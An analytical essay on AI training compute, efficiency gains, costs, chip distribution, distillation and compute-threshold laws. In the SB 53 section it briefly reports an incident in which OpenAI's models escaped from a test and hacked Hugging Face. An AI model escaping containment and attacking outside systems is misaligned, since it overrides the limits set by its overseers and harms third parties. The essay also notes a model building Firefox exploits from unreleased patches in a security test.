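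The comparison is much weaker as evidence about compute. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain. Over 15 years that is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Chinchilla's training compute. GPT-4 used about 45 times this brain estimate, but Carlsmith's plausible range extends a hundredfold in either direction, so the brain may have used more than GPT-4 or far less than GPT-3.

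A child may therefore use a great deal of computation on each word. Mandal and colleagues also used a lot of computation per word, by making hundreds of passes through a small collection of text. A method that learned the way a child does might solve the shortage of text and still need large data centres.

### Where the savings go

A tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as about a year and a half of growth in training compute at 4.5-fold a year. Suppose one developer can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and another can afford 10²⁶. A new method that makes both ten times as efficient lets the smaller developer match the larger one's old model, but the larger developer can now build a model that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP with the old method. The smaller developer catches up only if it keeps the new method secret or if the method stops working at the larger scale.

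A better method slightly weakens the case for scaling, because a further tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less when the loss is already lower. Whether that increase is still worth buying depends on what the improvement lets the model do. If the model can now write long programs that work, where they used to fail, a company may value the smaller improvement more than the previous one.

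DeepSeek increased its pretraining compute nearly threefold between V3 and V4-Pro, even though it is often cited as proof that frontier models can be cheap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, so it did not turn every efficiency gain into a larger training run. But its spending on compute kept growing quickly, as experiments, reinforcement learning and paying users all needed chips. Amodei's prediction that savings would not reduce spending has held up well, though he wrote that they would be "entirely devoted to training smarter models", and much of the money now goes on serving users.

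Some methods were developed mainly to make larger training runs possible, not to save compute. Patel and Han compared old and new training recipes and found a smaller gain from model design than from data, but they warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. As models grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and a run can become too slow to finish. Much research on model design removed these obstacles. A technique that lets a developer train on 100,000 chips without the run collapsing may do nothing for someone with eight chips, and it increases the demand for chips.

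### Does it take scale to find a better method?

A method that saves compute may still take a lot of compute to discover. Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab examined how often this was true of past advances, and he described the results in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI. They called an advance compute-independent if its benefits appear in small models and continue or grow in larger ones, and compute-dependent if it helps only with a lot of compute and does little for small models or even harms them.

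The team picked techniques that recur across families of models and tested them on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a 3.5-fold gain: layer normalisation (which keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range), rotary encoding, and FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate attention on a chip). The team relied on earlier research for compute-dependent advances, which suggested gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, nearly all from the transformer and its derivatives. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

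The 99% estimate depends on how the transformer is classified. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in tiny models, and that its advantage grew with scale. That makes it compute-independent by Josephson's own definition, and reclassifying it would overturn the estimate. Another of his examples, multi-query attention, saves memory in large models but gave no gain in training efficiency. The experiments also used only one model size, so they couldn't show directly how any gain changes with scale.

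Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a better example of a compute-dependent advance. It works only on problems a model can already solve some of the time, so it would probably have been wasted on GPT-2, as Epoch AI points out. Someone could have had the idea in 2019, but they would have needed a much larger model to find out that it worked.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed, even though few training runs take place at frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running for a week perform about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, about a thirteenth of GPT-3's training compute, and cost about $34,000 to rent. A university group could pay for one such test, but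 testing a thousand ideas this way would cost about $34 million.

Better judgement about which ideas to test would lower that cost. AI researchers might develop such judgement, or they might find many small improvements that work at any scale and multiply them together. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho thinks both are probably hard, because otherwise people would have found the improvements already. But he can't rule out that a very large number of capable AI researchers would succeed.

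AI researchers may find it easier to improve the data. According to Patel and Han, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has noted that automated researchers could find many of the kinds of improvements made to pretraining data in the past by training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results. They might find better practice tasks for reinforcement learning the same way. But filtering that helps a small model can have no effect on a large one, or even harm it, so the AI researchers would still need some larger runs to check their findings.

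### What would count as replacing scale

To show that a method had replaced scale, a developer would have to match a frontier model with a small fraction of its compute and then find that more compute brought no further gain. This already happens in narrow tasks. A model can multiply two 20-digit numbers exactly by running a Python program on an ordinary processor, and a larger model would get the same answer.

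For general language models, the coding startup Magic has come closest to the first half of that result. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares its models with leading open-weight models by how well they predict private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to mathematics problems. Scores are in bits per byte, a form of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and lower is better. Each of Magic's runs used about ten times as much compute as the one above it in the table.

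| Model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, smallest run | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| Magic, second run | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| Magic, third run | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, largest run | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, pretrained only | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |

Magic's third run cost around $0.5 million and roughly matched DeepSeek's model with about a fiftieth of the compute. That saving equals about two and a half years of growth in training compute. It came from tens of changes to the architecture, training procedure and data, which Magic found without the 100,000 chips of a large developer. Scale still mattered to the search, because many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones, and Magic's first attempts at larger runs kept failing.

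Part of the saving comes from Magic's choice of training data, which favoured programming and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, so the fiftyfold figure doesn't apply to every subject DeepSeek's model covers. Older open-weight models are also easier to improve on than frontier models. On private code, Magic needed 31 times less compute than Kimi K2, which implies about 12 times less than the more efficient Kimi K3. Magic couldn't make the same comparison with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they don't release their pretrained models.

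The results don't meet the second half of the test, because Magic's largest run was better than its third run on all three kinds of text. The improvement was less than half the previous one (on code, 0.008 against 0.020). The scores may be approaching the limit of how well any model can predict text, or the recipe may work less well in larger models. Magic plans to keep scaling, and another tenfold increase would help distinguish these explanations. If the scores then stopped improving, the company would still have to rule out a badly tuned run or a shortage of useful text before concluding that its method had made further scale unnecessary.

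## Who can afford to build these systems?

How much an organisation needs to spend depends on whether it wants to build the best model first, match that model later, or use somebody else's. Magic spent about $0.5 million on a training run for a model that roughly matched a leading open-weight model on three kinds of text. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter of 2026 to stay ahead of everyone else and to serve its customers.

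### Three very different bills

Being the first to build the best model costs by far the most. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending at close to $40 billion a year, based on its pace in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year and was due to reach $50 billion in 2026. Final training runs probably account for only a small part of this spending. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at rental prices, which many large companies could pay, but few of them could pay for the experiments needed to decide what goes into the run.

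A company willing to trail the leaders can spend much less. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro with about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $13 million at the same rental price. If the final run took a share of R&D compute similar to those at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, computing for the whole project cost roughly $55 million to $130 million, before salaries and data. Such companies reach the same capabilities later, however. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by at least four.

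Using an existing model is cheaper still. V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on 24 H100 chips, which rent for about $420,000 a year. Most users pay a provider by the token instead. A company can also adapt a smaller model. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of the company's own documents takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about $7 of chip time, though preparing the documents will cost far more.

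A model that is cheap to use can still have serious effects. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, some security patches for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model used the patches to develop attacks on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. Such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. The researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome.

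### Why cheaper training helps leaders too

Small developers gain from cheaper training, but so do large ones, which can use the savings to move further ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this argument out formally. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute. The function f_h converts money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

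Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then almost anyone could afford that accuracy, but a laboratory with $1,000 could pursue higher accuracy. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest developer to reach each new capability first, and the others to follow in order of budget.

The leading company's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a limit. Computers have read more than 99% of handwritten digits correctly since the early 2000s, so a richer company has little left to gain there. But in trading or litigation, the company with a slightly better model may win most of the rewards, because the aim is to beat an opponent. A leader can also tie customers to its other products while it is ahead, and keep them after rivals catch up.

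The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares the same efficiency improvements, and that developers can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading developers have raised their budgets faster than others and kept more of their methods secret, both of which widen their lead. But some developers release their models' parameters, others sell access, and thieves might steal a model, so an organisation can gain a capability without paying to train a model.

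### The case that the gap will close

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that shrinking returns will bring rich and poor developers together. Their leader and their "meek" follower both start with a budget of $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The follower's budget never grows, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. Together these give the follower 3.9 times as much effective compute each year, and the leader 14 times as much. The loss of each model follows a version of DeepMind's scaling law:

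L = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155)

C is effective compute. The table gives the formula's results for both developers. Its last column shows how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current one.

| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $190 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |
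| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then closes, even though the leader outspends the follower by a growing factor. With the flatter scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper, the peak comes after about ten years. The last row is impossible, because the leader would have to spend about as much as the whole world produces in a year. If the leader stops increasing its budget, however, it loses its advantage sooner.

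But the follower's delay keeps growing. After ten years it is nearly five years behind the leader, and after fifteen it is more than seven years behind. The two papers are compatible. Pilz and colleagues are right that the leader reaches each new level first, and Gundlach and colleagues are right that each new level is a smaller improvement in loss than the last. The remaining disagreement is over how much those smaller improvements are worth.

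Small reductions in loss have so far brought large gains in ability. Chinchilla's loss was lower than Gopher's by roughly the gap in the table after ten years, and it scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores to show that abilities converge as well, but that convergence is partly a property of the test. No model in their data scored above 80%, so the curve levels off there, and any two strong models must end up close together.

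Gundlach and colleagues also considered tasks that require several right answers in a row, and found that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task has more steps. If a leading model gets each step right 95% of the time and a cheaper one 90%, the leading model has a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step task and the cheaper one 12%. Agents that work for hours face many more steps. The researchers are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which teach models to do more than predict existing text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from these methods.

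Their argument is stronger for people who only run models. They estimate that a user with a fixed budget per token could run a model about nine times larger every year. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much training compute, so such a user soon reaches the best model available. Somebody still has to pay to train that model and make it available.

Prices have fallen at least as fast as this calculation assumes. Stewart reports in the October 2026 *Epoch Brief* that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year, four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing fell. Scarce chips can also run many more copies of a cheaper model. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5 at once, or 1.9 billion of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

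### What the delay of followers shows

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the gap to the best models is closing. On MMLU-Pro, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models at any price. When the researchers compared models by size instead, the gap was constant or growing.

More recent scores do not show followers catching up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a rise of about 17 points a year at the frontier. Ivanov found that the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The two periods only partly overlap, and much of the frontier's extra gain may have come after July, so this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. It is somewhat better evidence against the gap closing quickly.

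The delay can also be compared with the delay expected from a shortage of compute. If a developer has 1/k of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls g-fold a year, the developer catches up with the leader's present model after ln k / ln g years. The slowest rate below is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, and the others are MIRI's two figures for catching up.

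| Shortfall in compute | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 16-fold a year | Falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 21 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 30-fold | 37 months | 15 months | 10 months |

If Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5 is right, Anthropic used about 30 times as much compute to train it as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Even at the fastest rate, DeepSeek would need ten months to catch up, so compute and shared progress would not fully explain a delay of only seven months. Nesov's guess may be too high. DeepSeek may also have better methods than most, or have learned from stronger models, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. The faster rates already include some distillation, because they come from models whose developers could copy existing ones.

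### Who has the chips

According to Epoch AI figures reported by Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and the remaining 18% is in other countries. These figures describe where the chips are, so computing power that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia does not count towards China's share, which may also omit smuggled chips.

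A few companies control much of the American share. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, most of it in data centres that larger companies own or finance. Their income helps them keep it. Anthropic's annual revenue is running at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. The leading Chinese developers earn much less from AI:

| Developer | Annualised AI revenue |
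|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

These six together earn about a tenth as much as the two American companies. To match OpenAI's spending on compute in 2026, they would have to spend more than four times their combined AI revenue. ByteDance and Alibaba have large profits from other businesses to draw on, but Z.ai and MiniMax do not.

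Universities have fallen far behind companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the share of computing capacity owned by companies rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. A university group that rents 100 H100s for a year pays about $1.8 million and gets roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to train GPT-3 four times or to complete less than half of DeepSeek-V3's training, with nothing left for experiments.

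### How Chinese developers keep up

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times. Nvidia complied with the first version by making the H800, which has slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and wrote software that let the chips calculate while they waited for data from one another. The shortage gave DeepSeek a strong reason to save compute, but these savings would have helped it with better chips too.

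Export controls can hardly prevent a training run of V4-Pro's size, which would need about 2,900 H100s for 90 days, a tiny share of what China already has. The controls have more effect on the work before and after the final run. A developer short of chips can test fewer ideas, do less reinforcement learning and serve fewer customers, whose payments would help fund the next model. The leading American developers have increased their total compute three- or fourfold a year, so the controls probably hold Chinese companies back more in finding new methods than in copying existing ones.

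Some chips still reach China. Chinese trade data for the 15 months to June 2025 show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia's data show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Stewart, Epoch AI considers the discrepancy consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, but not proof of it. That amount is less than a tenth of the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre in the United States. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which gives them computing power without importing hardware.

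Developers that release their models openly learn from one another. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design very close to DeepSeek-V3's, which DeepSeek had published in detail along with the model's parameters. Each open release saves the other developers some experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic have to find out separately what works, unless employees move between them or a method leaks.

Distillation from American models may be another advantage. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has an interest in the accusation, because it competes with these companies and has campaigned for tighter export controls. Even at 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, a thousandth of V4-Pro's pretraining text, so they could not have supplied most of the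 models' knowledge. But Cheng and colleagues greatly changed a model's abilities with only 40,000 worked solutions, so 16 million exchanges could have made a big difference to post-training.

Mertens and colleagues also found that developers behind the frontier benefit most from gains in efficiency. When they included small developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell nearly 8,000-fold in about two years. That figure excludes the compute used for any teacher model. They concluded that a developer without enough compute will probably fall behind at the frontier, even if it becomes very efficient at building less capable models.

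Developers outside China have come to depend on models released by Chinese companies. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026), who opposes the idea on the website Techdirt. Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed it only after people noticed that their names were missing, and Anthropic had still not signed by the end of the month. A restriction would leave DeepSeek's costs unchanged, but it would deprive American universities and start-ups of the cheapest way to get a strong model.

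### Public machines and scattered chips

Governments have built computers that researchers can use without paying commercial rates. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips comparable to H100s. Many projects share it, but a team that had the whole machine for 90 days could do 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4 took in 2023.

Swiss universities have gone further than most in building their own models. In 2025 they released Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens with a national supercomputer. By the formula 6ND, training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as for DeepSeek-V3, which nevertheless does better on general tests. The Swiss team had other aims, including using only data it could defend legally and covering more than 1,000 languages. Still, the comparison suggests that a public laboratory needs experienced staff and money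 for experiments as much as it needs chips.

Another approach is to combine chips in different places. This is difficult with ordinary training because the chips must synchronise their adjustments to the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that means exchanging about 20 gigabytes each time, which takes nearly three minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the groups combine their results, so they communicate about 500 times less.

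The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, 1/350 of the amount used to train GPT-4. Such projects show that separate sites can train one model, but they don't make each operation cheaper. They help groups that can borrow idle chips in several places. A large company, with far more chips at each site, can use the same idea to get around a shortage of power at any one of them.

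### Laws that count operations

Several lawmakers use training compute to single out the few models that might be dangerous. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk.

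California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some means of checking it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

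Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the threshold in California's SB 53 misses models that Anthropic itself places at the frontier. He said the threshold also left outside the rules an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

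Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. When a bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress in October, he wrote that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his further argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and that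 compliance costs would favour rich laboratories.

The implied figure of 10²⁷ FLOP might be right for the very largest models, but it can't be right for most of the Claude models released in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess of that figure for Anthropic's Mythos. Sacks has a better point about start-ups, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million in rent today and will cost about $3 million in five years if each dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations every year. A revenue test like California's would exempt small companies whatever happens to the price of chips.

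Lowering the compute threshold gains only limited time. According to the table of delays, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²⁵ after about ten months at MIRI's median rate, or two years at the slower one. DeepSeek has already pretrained V4-Pro with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, though later training may have pushed the total above that. A developer can also distil a large model into a small one, whose own training may stay below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model trained above it.

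Some dangerous models may never come near either line. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. For general-purpose models, they expect large developers to discover new dangers first, and want governments to prepare defences before others catch up. If others are seven months behind, governments would have little time to repair the world's software, let alone develop a vaccine.

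Low compute requirements also make international agreements harder to enforce. In reply to McCandlish's disclosure, backslashN worried about a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithms while inspectors watched every computer large enough to use them. Another commenter thought secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause on AI development couldn't last as long. Nesov was less alarmed because he estimated that matching Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the newest methods. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a site that drew 45 megawatts for three months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only a tenth of that power and be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.
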